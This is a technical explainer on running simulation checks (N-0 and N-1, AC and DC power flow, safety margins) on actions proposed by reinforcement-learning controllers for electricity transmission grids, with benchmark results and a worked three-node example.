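# Checking a learned controller's actions by simulation before they reach the power grid

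## How a grid is kept within its limits, and what a learned controller would do

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines and substations that carries electricity from power stations to the towns and factories that use it. Operators in a control centre watch it around the clock, and when a line or a voltage nears its limit, they change the grid's connections or the output of its generators. Since 2019, public competitions have drawn researchers into training programs that propose such changes. Such a program is called a learned controller, or policy. It is usually a neural network that learns, from data or by trial and error, to choose a control action based on the observed state of the grid. A simulation check computes the consequences of a proposed action on a model of the grid and compares them with the grid's limits before anyone carries the action out. Operators already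 check their own ideas this way because of how electricity moves through the grid.

### Flows and cascades

Nobody can send power from a particular generator to a particular customer. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* that power divides among all the available paths, with lines of lower resistance carrying more of it. Operators cannot change a line's resistance in real time, but they can change the flows by adjusting what the generators feed in and how the lines connect to one another.

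The heat a current produces in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so 20 per cent more current produces 44 per cent more heat. Hot metal expands, which makes the line sag. *Power Grid 101*, a tutorial notebook, explains that if the line sags far enough, it touches the tree below, and the tree catches fire or the line breaks. To prevent this, protection equipment automatically disconnects a line once its flow has exceeded a threshold, called the thermal limit, for a set time.

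The disconnection saves the line, but the rest of the grid now has the same power to move over one path fewer. Engineers estimate where the flow goes with a line outage distribution factor, the fraction of a lost line's flow that turns up on some other line. In the notation of Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, slightly simplified:

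new flow on A = old flow on A + L × (flow that B carried)

Here B is the lost line, A is a surviving line, and L is the factor. If B carried 200 megawatts (MW) and L is 0.4, A gains 80 MW. If A was already carrying 150 MW, it now carries 230 MW, which exceeds its limit of 200 MW. Unless somebody reduces its load, its own protection will disconnect it too, and other lines will have to absorb the 230 MW. A chain of disconnections like this is called a cascade, and it can end in a blackout.

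### Three duties and one common measure

Kelly and colleagues list three conditions that operators must maintain everywhere on the network at all times. Lines and transformers must stay within their thermal limits, voltages must stay within about 90 to 110 per cent of their design values, and generation must match consumption. The grid's frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, shows how closely generation and consumption match. A deviation of roughly 2 hertz would probably bring down the whole system.

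Research on learned controllers deals mostly with the thermal limits. Its standard measure is line loading, written ρ, which is the flow on a line divided by the line's thermal limit (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). A line at ρ = 0.95 has 5 per cent of its capacity to spare, and a line above 1 is overloaded.

Line loading is a convenient measure, but it covers only one of the three duties. Fast voltage increases and cascading generator disconnections cut off power to continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, according to an expert panel's final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* page lists oscillations and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that sustains voltage and does no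 useful work) among the causes. A check of line loadings alone would miss that kind of failure.

### Power flow, contingencies and the N-1 rule

Every simulation check relies on a power flow calculation, which computes the voltages and line flows from the generation, the demand and the network's connections. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018), a report on the software for the first competition, gives it as Y = S(X, τ), where Y is the flows, X is the injections (what generators put in and customers take out) and τ is the topology, or pattern of connections. The calculation assumes that the grid has settled into a steady state, so it leaves out whatever happens in the seconds before that.

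Transmission grids run on alternating current (AC), and the full AC equations are nonlinear, so a solver must use repeated approximation, for instance Newton's method. A faster method, misleadingly called DC power flow, assumes that lines lose no power, that every voltage is close to its nominal value, and that the voltage angles at the two ends of a line are almost equal. These assumptions make the equations linear and quick to solve, but the result doesn't cover voltage limits or reactive power. The outage factor L above relies on the same approximation.

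A power flow for the present moment also needs a starting point. The control centre's measurements are noisy and incomplete, so its software first computes a state estimate from them, a best guess at the present state of the grid. Any error in that estimate carries over into each prediction that starts from it.

Operators then run two tests on the model. The N-0 test checks whether the grid stays within its limits with all present equipment working. The N-1 test checks whether it would still do so after a contingency, the unplanned loss of a single element such as a line or a generator. Suppose two identical parallel lines are the only route for the power they carry, and each is at ρ = 0.6. They pass N-0, but if one fails, the other jumps to 1.2, so they fail N-1. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues say the operator has to act on contingencies ahead of time.

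Testing N-1 takes a lot of computation. Lerousseau reports that dispatchers at RTE, the French transmission operator, usually run many simulations of the current grid, each with one element out of service. He puts the French grid at more than 6,500 nodes, 3,000 generating units and 10,000 branches, so testing only the branches would take some 10,000 power flows for one moment and one topology.

### Topology actions and redispatch

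When a line is overloaded, or would be after a contingency, operators can switch a line in or out, split or join the busbars of a substation, change the output of generators or, as a last resort, cut off customers. Kelly and colleagues rank these remedies in that order, from cheapest to most expensive. A busbar is the conductor inside a substation to which lines, generators and loads connect. Most substations in this research have two, and moving some elements from one to the other splits a single junction into two, which redirects the flow. Line switching and busbar changes are both called topology actions. RTE's dispatchers rarely open a line except for maintenance, because doing so reduces the grid's capacity. Lerousseau reports that most of their manual interventions split substations.

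Redispatch means changing planned generation. One generator lowers its output, others make up the difference, and the network operator, which does not own the plants, pays for the disruption. Redispatch takes time because generators can only ramp up or down so fast, and a plant that is off may need hours to start. It is fairly easy to handle mathematically, though, because the choice is one continuous number per generator, and a small change in that number usually produces a small change in the power flows.

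Topology actions have the opposite character. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark that they designed together with grid operators, call them virtually free, since they only involve remotely activating a switch. (The same paper has a footnote on an unsettled debate about how often equipment can switch without wearing out.) The trouble is the number of them. With n elements and two busbars there are 2ⁿ ways to assign elements to bars, and half of these are duplicates, because swapping the two bars changes nothing. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹. Next come off the arrangements in which one bar holds generators or loads but no line, since those elements would have no connection to the rest of the grid. With g generators and l loads, this removes 2^(g+l) − 1 arrangements. *PowRL*, a 2022 paper on a competition entry, applies the formula to a substation with 12 lines, 4 generators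 and 1 load, and *PowRL* (2022) arrives at 65,536 − 32 + 1 = 65,505 valid configurations. (Marchesini and colleagues print the formula with −1 at the end where the derivation gives +1, a difference of two configurations that matters only to someone copying it into code.)

Configurations at different substations can also be combined, so even a small grid can have many topologies. The test grid in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) has only 112 individual substation configurations in total, but they combine into more than 23 million topologies, some of which would split the grid into islands.

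Operators want help here. On a grid the size of France's, testing all 65,505 arrangements of one large substation against the loss of each branch would take about 650 million power-flow calculations, too many to run while a line is heating up. Kelly and colleagues write that, with existing tools, operators rely on their mental model of the network and on past experience, and that cheap remedies they have never tried go unused. Experience also becomes less useful as wind and solar generation change the usual pattern of flows.

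### The control room's habit of simulating first

Operators routinely check an action in simulation before taking it, however they came up with it. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), who work in research and development at RTE, describe the routine there in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. Operators who see a problem coming mostly explore solutions by hand, then validate their decision in a simulation tool. Day-ahead studies suggest what might go wrong and which actions to consider, and during the day operators use forecasts for the next few hours in five-minute steps. This requires a lot of manual entry and simulation. The tools evaluate snapshots, so operators have to judge an action's longer-term consequences themselves.

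On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz left this step out. It had planned with its neighbours to switch off the 380-kilovolt Diele–Conneforde line in the early hours of 5 November. It then changed the time and told them very late, and nobody prepared and checked the new plan, according to the *Interim Report* (2006) of UCTE, the body that then coordinated the continental European grid. Slides from EPRG (2024), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, summarise the investigators' findings. E.ON wrongly judged from experience, without a simulation, that the grid would remain N-1 secure with the line out. As the grid came under more strain, E.ON changed the topology of the Landesbergen substation, again without a numerical analysis, because of the rush. This made matters worse and caused the first line to trip. Many more lines then tripped, and the interconnected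 grid broke into three areas, according to the European regulators' group ERGEG. Resynchronising them took 38 minutes.

The Landesbergen decision was a topology action, chosen quickly by people who knew their network, and a learned controller would propose the same kind of action. Running the controller's proposals through a grid model first applies a check that control rooms already expect of their staff. Researchers have largely adopted this check too. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that many approaches rely on simulation or search during operation to evaluate candidate actions before taking them.

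### Reinforcement learning, Grid2Op and L2RPN

Most learned controllers for grids are trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning (RL). At each step the program observes a state s, which for a grid means the flows, generation, demand and present connections, then takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to maximise the expected value of the sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps t. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Marchesini and colleagues, for example, use a reward with three terms: a bonus for each step that the grid survives, a term that rises with spare line capacity and turns negative under overload, and a penalty for redispatch and energy losses. The trained policy needs only milliseconds to choose an action, which explains much of the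 interest in RL. The reward penalises overloads during training, but it does not forbid one in any particular state.

A controller cannot be trained by trial and error on a live grid, so RTE built Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. RTE has used it for most of its "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions. The first, in 2019, used a test grid of 14 substations. Later competitions have used one with 118, and have added planned maintenance, batteries and a large share of renewable generation.

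Time in Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps, so a 30-day episode has 8,640 steps. At each step the policy submits an action, and the simulator computes the new state of the grid and returns it with the reward. Under the defaults in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line can exceed its limit for two steps before the simulator disconnects it. If the flow passes a higher threshold, twice the limit in the documentation's example, the simulator disconnects the line at once. Lines disconnected for either reason stay out for ten steps. The policy may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step. If an action breaks such a rule, the simulator replaces it with "do nothing", according to Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game*. Competitions adjust these numbers. The 2026 edition, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe it, allows one substation change and one line operation in each region of the grid,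 and makes the policy wait three steps before it can change the same element again.

An episode ends early, with a "game over", if a load or generator is disconnected, the grid splits into separate parts, or the power-flow equations have no solution. A disconnected load means that some customers' demand goes unmet. Grid2Op's documentation describes the software as a research testbed that has not been tested in production.

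Several of the simplifications matter to anyone building a check on top of the simulator. The policy receives the complete state of the simulated grid, while a control room has only an estimate. The simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand. The basic rules also amount to an N-0 setting, as van der Sar and colleagues point out, while real operators work to N-1. To narrow that gap, the organisers added an opponent in 2020, a program that disconnects lines without warning. Surviving it is still a weaker test than N-1, because a policy meets only the outages that occur in its episodes and the opponent's attacks are partly predictable. In the 2026 edition, the opponent abandons an attack on a region if one of the lines it could have targeted there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a controller that holds one such line open in each region,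 which prevents some of the attacks but would not stop lightning from disconnecting another line.

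## Why operators do not rely on a learned policy alone

Operators have good reasons not to connect a trained policy directly to their switches, even though it picks an action far faster than a dispatcher can and some policies have kept a small simulated grid running for most of a month. The first reason concerns the quantity that training maximises.

### Rare disasters and average reward

The expected reward that RL maximises is an average weighted by probability, so a small gain at nearly every step can outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two policies each run a grid for a 30-day month of 8,640 steps, without discounting:

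- A cautious policy earns 0.90 per step and never causes a blackout. Its total is 7,776.
- A bold policy spends less on redispatch and earns 0.95 per step, or 8,208 in a normal month. In one month out of 100 it causes a blackout halfway through and earns nothing more, so that month's total is 4,104.

The bold policy's expected total is 0.99 × 8,208 + 0.01 × 4,104 ≈ 8,167. Training would select it, even though it blacks out the grid about once every eight years. It would have the higher score unless blackouts occurred in more than about 10 per cent of months, which is more than one a year.

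The designer can subtract a penalty for each blackout. In this example, a penalty above roughly 39,100, about five months of the cautious policy's earnings, would reverse the ranking. But if the bold policy caused a blackout in only one month out of 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed about 428,000. No single penalty works in every case, and to choose one the designer would need to know how likely a blackout is.

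In RL2Grid, the benchmark that researchers at MIT built with colleagues at RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO, a policy stops collecting reward after a blackout but receives no separate penalty, much as in the example above. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) weight survival at 1.0 and line capacity and cost at 0.5 each, values they tuned in a preliminary search.

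Discounting can further reduce the weight given to a future disaster. With γ = 0.99, an event one day ahead (288 steps) counts for 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 5.5 per cent, of its full weight. This matters for topology actions because a new arrangement that suits the flows at night may overload a line when demand rises the next day.

### Survival on RL2Grid

RL2Grid measures how well ordinary training works. Its tasks last a month and use grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. All include planned maintenance, and some add an opponent. Before training any policy, Marchesini and colleagues spent 72 hours on a computer cluster sampling topology actions and ranking them by how long the grid survived. At the easiest level, the policy chooses from 50 of the best actions.

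They then trained three standard model-free algorithms, meaning that the policy does not simulate an action before taking it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy through a series of limited changes, performed best on the smallest grid. The table gives PPO's average survival rate at the easiest level. A rate of 1 means the grid ran for the whole month.

| Grid | Plain PPO | PPO with the idle rule | PPO with the restoring rule |
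|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and line attacks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, line attacks and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In a 30-day month, 0.74 is about 22 days and 0.06 is less than two. The two rules come from operators' practice and earlier competition entries. Under the idle rule, the policy acts only when some line's loading exceeds 95 per cent. The restoring rule uses the same threshold, but while all lines are below it, software also returns the grid to its original topology, one substation at a time. Both rules leave fewer decisions to the learned policy, and survival rose on every grid. But on the larger grids, even the better rule kept the power on for less than nine days on average.

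A policy could score 0.99 and still have one month in 50 end in a blackout halfway through, which no operator would accept.

Marchesini and colleagues used basic algorithms that usually serve as building blocks for stronger ones, and they capped each run at 48 hours. The versions with operators' rules need more computation per step, so they trained for considerably fewer steps in that time. The basic algorithms and the time cap probably kept the scores below what a well-funded team could reach. But the test is also easier than a control room's job, because its data are synthetic and it uses random line outages instead of a full N-1 test.

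A follow-up project, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), used more computing power, about 120,000 processor-hours. It divided each grid among several policies, since real grids also have several control zones, and tested the results on two years of data. On the 14-substation grid, a multi-agent version of PPO called MAPPO achieved a survival rate of 0.79, compared with 0.18 for doing nothing. A single PPO policy that observed the whole grid reached 0.38. (This score is not directly comparable with the 2025 PPO score of 0.74, which is an average over training episodes.) Another multi-agent algorithm, QPLEX, scored 0.04, which is worse than doing nothing.

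The idle rule, which was very useful in 2025, reduced survival to about 0.20 when several policies shared the 14-substation grid. The team thinks this was probably because the rule gave the policies too few chances to practise coordinated changes. On the 118-substation grid, MAPPO failed completely at topology control.

PPO did better on redispatch, scoring 0.67 on the 118-substation grid, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing. In 2025, plain PPO had scored no more than 0.25 on any 118-substation redispatch task. The newer policy had a reward based directly on line loading, a rule that reconnected lines automatically, and roughly ten million training steps. This is substantial progress, but episodes on this grid last only a week, so the average run still failed before the end of the fifth day.

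Marchesini and colleagues trace the failures of topology control on large grids to four causes. Good switching sequences are so rare among tens of thousands of options that exploration seldom finds them. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* also stresses this difficulty. An action that frees capacity in one zone often overloads lines far away, which did not happen on the small grid. Penalties arrive late and apply to the whole grid, so training cannot easily link them to the action responsible. An early mistake can also leave the grid in a state that no later action can fix. More computing time would help with finding good sequences, but the distant overloads and unrecoverable states come from the grid itself.

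### Training with explicit limits

Instead of folding the limits into the reward, a designer can state them as constraints. Each constraint has a cost, which counts violations, and a threshold τ that the expected total cost C must not exceed. The usual solution, the Lagrangian method, turns the constraint back into a penalty and maximises

expected reward − λ × (C − τ)

The algorithm raises the weight λ while the average cost C is above the threshold τ and lowers it when C is below. If C is 5, τ is 2 and λ is 10, the policy loses 10 × (5 − 2) = 30 points, but it still gains 10 overall if the violations add 40 points of reward. A policy that meets the constraint does so on average, over the situations that occurred in training. A threshold of zero is stricter because costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if there are no violations, but the algorithm still has to reach that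 average.

RL2Grid offers two such constraints. One has a threshold of zero and is violated whenever demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes an island. The other counts, at every step, the lines that are overloaded or that protection has disconnected because of overload, so a line at ρ = 1.01 counts as much as one at 1.5.

On the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues found that Lagrangian PPO had worse overloads, scored by severity and duration, than the policies trained without constraints, even though constraints of this kind should reduce overloads. It also failed to control the grid effectively and frequently exceeded its thresholds. The team suspects that the algorithm had trouble optimising anything in the constrained task.

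In the 2026 follow-up, constrained policies came closer to staying within the limits but did not keep the grid running through the test. The best kept it running for 19% of the test, about the same as doing nothing, and the other three for 4% or less. Part of the reduction in measured overload may be due to these early collapses, which leave little time for overloads to accumulate.

Better training can make a learned policy safer. Marzari and colleagues recorded the states in which a policy had taken unsafe actions and restarted some training episodes from those states, less often as training went on. The tests used a grid with six substations, three loads and four generators, with 50 runs per method. These policies earned more reward and spent less time with lines above 95 per cent loading, and the Lagrangian versions also improved. But these are average results on a very small grid, and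 they do not establish that a policy respects a limit in every state. To forbid an action outright, the designer needs software outside the policy, such as the shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), which simulates one step ahead.

### Conditions outside the training data

However long training lasts, a learned policy is trained only on events that its simulator can generate. Marchesini and colleagues trained their redispatch policies for ten million five-minute steps, or about 95 years of grid time, but used only synthetic data for February, chosen because conditions are harder then. Their simulator leaves out fast transients and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment and inverters (the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid). The policies were therefore never trained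 on a sequence like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

Good test scores do little to settle this worry if the test and training data were generated in the same way. The scores show how well the policy handles new days similar to those in its training data, but not what it would do during a heatwave worse than any in the data, or after two simultaneous failures that the simulator never produced.

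The grid also changes. The simulator gives the policy a list of 473 numbers for the 14-substation grid and 4,460 for the 118-substation grid, with entries for every line and generator. When the operator builds a new line, the list gets longer, and an ordinary network has to be adapted and retrained to accept it. Networks that represent the grid as a graph may handle this better, and Marchesini and colleagues recommend research on them.

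A learned policy can also fail in familiar conditions. Marzari and colleagues point out that small changes in a deep network's input can flip its output to an unsafe action. Errors in a state estimate could be enough to cause this. If a policy splits a substation when a line's loading reads 0.96 but does nothing sensible at 0.97, a measurement error of 0.01 can change which it does.

Formal verification can search for such flaws. An engineer writes down a property, for instance that the policy never opens line A while line B's loading is above 0.9, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a given range. Marzari and colleagues note that people have to write the properties by hand, which may be unworkable for complex tasks, and that the proof problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as neural networks grow. They consider verification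 too slow to run during training.

### Reasons that a person can check

A dispatcher who wants to split a substation can tell a colleague which line the split will relieve and what happens if a neighbouring line fails, and the colleague can check this reasoning for mistakes. A policy network computes a score for each action from its list of input numbers, using many learned weights, none of which corresponds to a reason that a colleague could check.

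Marzari and colleagues hope to explain a policy's choices with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have had to differ for the policy to choose something else. An explanation might be that with line A at 85 per cent instead of 97, the policy would have done nothing. They cite a recent survey that found the existing methods limited when applied to RL. Even if the explanation were correct, the dispatcher would learn from it only that line A triggered the action, not whether the action is safe. A power flow calculation predicts the flow on every line, which an engineer can check, although it does not explain the policy's choice.

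How much this matters to operators themselves is less certain than the literature suggests. Marzari and colleagues, who work at universities, write that human operators cannot accept decisions they cannot understand. They support this with a link to a UK parliamentary research briefing and report no interviews or survey of control-room staff. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), researchers built an assistant from an agent trained for fully autonomous control and chose, on operators' behalf, to leave the final decision to a person to preserve human control and accountability.

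Most of the evidence from operators comes from joint projects. Employees of RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO helped write RL2Grid, and RTE employees helped write the follow-up. The follow-up reports that transmission operators stressed in discussions that one local decision can affect the entire grid, so the team applied constraint costs to all the policies jointly. The team calls the power sector "rightly conservative" but sees clear interest in RL. Before wider adoption, it recommends offline simulation, safety filters and a period in shadow mode, in which the policy proposes actions on live data but nobody carries them out. These views come from people who chose to work on learned controllers, so they may be more favorable than those of dispatchers on shift.

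### The price of one error

Operators require such high reliability because a local decision can affect the wider grid. One badly chosen switching action can start a cascade that crosses borders, as happened in November 2006, whereas a wrong answer in many other uses of machine learning affects a single customer or picture.

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes also makes 105,120 decisions a year. If only one in 100,000 started a cascade (an illustrative figure), the grid would suffer about one cascade a year. The idle rule reduces the number of decisions, but the policy still chooses the action when a line is close to its limit, which is when a mistake does the most damage.

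### The case for letting the policy act

Human judgement is not a safe default either. The 2006 disturbance began when operators trusted their experience and skipped the simulation. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) cites the Texas outages of early 2021, in which human operators struggled with rare events, and calls for tools that help them decide quickly. Rare events are hard for people for much the same reason as for neural networks, since neither has had much practice with them.

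RL2Grid and its follow-up compare learned policies with each other, with simple rules and with doing nothing, but neither reports how long a team of dispatchers would keep the same simulated grid running. A survival rate of 0.18 on 118 substations is plainly inadequate for a real grid, but without a human score to compare it with, it does not show that a person with today's tools would do better on that task.

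Delay is also risky. An overloaded line keeps heating while a dispatcher studies the options, and if nobody finds a cheap switching remedy in time, operators have to use costly redispatch instead. Marchesini and colleagues argue that traditional optimisation tools increasingly struggle as wind and solar power make conditions change faster, and that this is why operators are interested in RL.

Automatic protection handles emergencies that leave no time for analysis. A policy that acts once every five minutes is too slow for these cases, however quickly its network computes. Its speed is most useful in the minutes after a moderate overload, when there is time to make a decision but not to search every option.

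In those minutes, the need for speed is a stronger reason to use a learned policy for the search than to skip the check. An N-1 test of a single proposal takes a tiny fraction of the 650 million power flows needed to test every arrangement of a large substation, and an N-0 test takes one. A policy that narrows the search to one candidate therefore saves most of the computation, even if that candidate is then checked by simulation.

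## Running the check, step by step

A simulation check of one proposed action has eight steps:

1. Take the latest state estimate.
2. Apply the proposed action to a copy of the grid model.
3. Add the forecast of generation and demand for the next interval.
4. Solve the power flow.
5. Test line loading, voltage, islanding (whether part of the grid has lost its connection to the rest) and unserved demand.
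6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each contingency on a list.
7. Pass the action if the results meet every limit, and otherwise fail it.
8. Log the result.

Step 6 turns this from an N-0 check into an N-1 check. A grid small enough to solve by hand shows how much difference that step can make.

### A three-node example

Suppose a generator at node A supplies a load of 160 MW at node C. Two lines run directly from A to C, and a third route runs through node B on lines A–B and B–C. Each of the four lines can carry up to 100 MW, and all have the same reactance, which is the main part of a transmission line's opposition to alternating current. A learned controller can do nothing, open line A–B, or move 30 MW of generation from A to a plant at B.

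In DC power flow, the flow on a line equals the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, divided by its reactance. Since the reactances here are equal, a suitable choice of units makes the flow in megawatts equal to the difference in angle. Let the angle at C be zero, the angle at A be a, and the angle at B be b. Each direct line then carries a, A–B carries a − b, and B–C carries b. The power leaving A and B must equal the power generated there:

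at A: 2a + (a − b) = generation at A

at B: b − (a − b) = generation at B

If the controller does nothing, A generates 160 MW and B generates none. The equation for B gives b = a/2, so the equation for A becomes 2.5a = 160, and a = 64. Each direct line carries 64 MW and the route through B carries 32 MW.

If one direct line is lost, the term 2a becomes a, so 1.5a = 160 and a = 106.7. The surviving direct line is then at 107 per cent of its limit. The line outage distribution factor L, which is two-thirds here, gives the same answer: 64 + ⅔ × 64 = 106.7. Losing A–B or B–C is less serious, because it leaves 80 MW on each direct line.

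Opening A–B also puts 80 MW on each direct line, which is within the limit. But if one of them then fails, the other must carry all 160 MW. L rises from two-thirds to 1 because no other path remains, so a program that reused the factors from before the switching would predict a loading of 133 per cent instead of 160.

With 30 MW moved to B, the equations are 3a − b = 130 and 2b − a = 30, so a = 58 and b = 44. Without one direct line, the first equation becomes 2a − b = 130, and a rises to 96.7.

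| Proposal | Each direct line (MW) | A–B (MW) | B–C (MW) | Highest loading, N-0 | Highest loading after losing a direct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 64 | 32 | 32 | 64% | 107% |
| Open A–B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 160% |
| Move 30 MW from A to B | 58 | 14 | 44 | 58% | 97% |

All three proposals pass an N-0 check, but only the redispatch passes an N-1 check. The contingency list here contains just the four lines. To test the loss of the generator at A as well, the program would need the maximum output of the plant at B.

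In the critical case, one of the two direct lines fails. If A–B stays closed, demand is D megawatts, and the controller has moved S megawatts to B, the other direct line then carries (2D − S)/3 megawatts.

### The state, the action and the forecast

The state estimate has to be recent enough to describe the grid that will receive the action. If a direct line tripped a minute ago and the estimate is two minutes old, the check starts from a loading of 64 per cent when the real figure is 107. The program should therefore compare switch positions with the latest signals just before execution, and start again if they have changed. (Measurement errors are a separate problem, and a later section deals with them.)

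Loading a grid model can take longer than solving it. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool that searches for topology actions during operational planning. Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany, developed it with a German research centre, and planners at two European operators are testing it. The tool has 15 minutes in total. In a representative run, importing the grid took 7 of them, largely because the software had to assemble the model from more than 50 files. A check that runs every five minutes therefore has to keep its model in memory and update only what has changed.

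The program then applies the action to a copy of the working model, so a rejected trial leaves the original unchanged. For a topology action, it should apply the actual switch movements, not just the desired end state. Westerbeck and colleagues discard arrangements that look valid on a simplified diagram but can't be produced by the substation's switches.

An action with several switch movements also passes through intermediate states. On one of the two grids in the study, no split or disconnection worked on its own, and only combinations helped. Two splits together reduced the total overload after contingencies from 1,269 MW to 163 MW. An operator who carries out such a pair one switch at a time first puts the grid into a worse state, so the check should cover the intermediate state too.

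Redispatch takes effect gradually. If the plants in the three-node example can shift 10 MW every five minutes, moving 30 MW takes 15 minutes. When S is 10, losing one direct line would put 103 MW on the other, and this load doesn't fall to the 100 MW limit until S reaches 20. The grid therefore fails N-1 for the first ten minutes, even though the action passes a check of its end state alone.

The next step is to account for forecast demand. With 30 MW moved to B, the grid passes N-1 as long as demand at C is no higher than 165 MW. If demand there is 160 MW now but is forecast to be 167 MW in the next interval, a check based on present demand wrongly passes the move.

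How far ahead to simulate is a matter of judgement. One interval is enough for an action that the controller can reverse five minutes later. But a new topology often stays in place for hours and may have to carry the evening peak load. Simulating several intervals can catch problems that appear later, but it relies on less certain forecasts and on an assumption about what the controller will do in the meantime, often nothing.

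It also helps to run the simulation with more than one forecast. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* reports an experiment in which wind output differed from the forecast by 10 or 25 per cent. More than three-quarters of the planned topology actions still reduced congestion, but a few caused much worse overloads than doing nothing.

### DC or AC power flow

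The three-node flows came from the DC method, which calculates only real power. A line's thermal limit applies to its current, and reactive power adds to that current. Suppose the surviving direct line in the redispatch case carries 30 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) as well as its 96.7 MW. Its combined apparent power would be √(96.7² + 30²) ≈ 101 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which exceeds the line's limit, so the one proposal that passed N-1 would fail. A voltage below the design value would raise the current further.

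Topology actions can also change voltages sharply. Titz, Witthaut and colleagues (2025), in *Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization*, simulated splitting a substation in a small test grid. The voltage on one busbar fell from 225 to 198 kilovolts, a 12 per cent drop that a DC calculation could not have detected. If 225 kilovolts is the design value, the new voltage is below the usual band of 90 to 110 per cent.

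Westerbeck and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how often this matters. Their tool searches with a fast DC solver, then runs a full AC contingency analysis on some of the best results. On one operator's grid, 16.9 per cent of the candidates passed. About a quarter failed because AC power flow showed that the overloads had not improved, or that more lines were overloaded, although DC had predicted an improvement. Many others failed because the AC solver found no solution.

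That pass rate is probably lower than a learned controller's proposals would achieve. It comes from a single moment on a heavily loaded grid, and the search chose candidates by their DC results, which favours those that look better under DC than they are. But a policy trained on a DC simulator could have the same bias.

The advantage of DC load flow is speed. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (2025) describes a solver for evaluating very large numbers of topologies, calculating only real power flows. According to Titz and colleagues, DC methods on graphics processors have reached billions of power flows per second. Their own method, a linear approximation that includes voltage and reactive power, calculates about three million per second on a model of the British grid with 2,224 nodes. For the split substation above, it predicted 201 kilovolts, close to the AC result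 of 198.

For the same British model, a conventional AC solver on one processor core completed 98 power flows per second. At that rate, simulating all 2,083 of the model's branch outages would take about 21 seconds. This is far too slow for searching thousands of topologies, but fast enough to check one proposal well within a five-minute interval. So the final check should use AC, even if a DC method helped find the proposal.

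An AC solver starts from a guess at the voltages, calculates how far the power at each node is out of balance, corrects the guess and repeats until the imbalance is negligible. Sometimes it never converges. Westerbeck and colleagues list a poor initial guess, bad data, feedback between regulating devices and voltage collapse as possible causes. They suspect that collapse caused a large share of their failures, but they could not easily identify the cause of a given failure. The program can retry from a different starting point, such as the solution from before the action. If that also fails, the check has to fail the action, because it has no predicted state to compare with the limits.

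### Limits and margins

Once it has a solution, the program compares each line's loading with a threshold. The obvious choice is 1.0, the line's full limit. Lerousseau counts a line at exactly 1.0 as overloaded, while the example code in Grid2Op's documentation rejects only values above 1. A lower threshold leaves room for errors in the forecast and the model. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) starts to act when any line's loading exceeds 90 per cent. It then simulates its candidate actions in order of preference and executes the first one that brings the highest loading below 90 per cent.

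The 90 per cent threshold is an N-0 margin, and it doesn't replace an N-1 test. Opening A–B in the three-node example gives a loading of 80 per cent, which meets the threshold, but one fault then takes the remaining line to 160 per cent. A margin can also apply to the N-1 results. With a threshold of 95 per cent after a contingency, the redispatch of 30 MW fails and the controller has to move 35 MW. The network operator pays for the extra 5 MW whether or not the forecast is wrong.

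Engineers can also set a margin by making the test harder instead of lowering the threshold. An example in the documentation page Grid2Op's *Simulator* raises all loads and generation by 5 per cent before solving the power flow. In the three-node grid, this would take the redispatch from 97 to 101.5 per cent after the loss of a direct line. The advantage is that engineers can choose a stress that resembles the error they fear. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* suggests raising demand in one area, adding renewable output or disconnecting lines.

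Some agents have no loading threshold for accepting an action. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that won both tracks of the 2020 L2RPN competition. The agent simulates up to 100 candidate actions, removes those that break the grid's rules, and picks the one with the lowest predicted maximum loading. Because the selection formula contains no loading limit, the chosen action may still leave a line overloaded, so a separate pass criterion is needed to determine whether it is acceptable.

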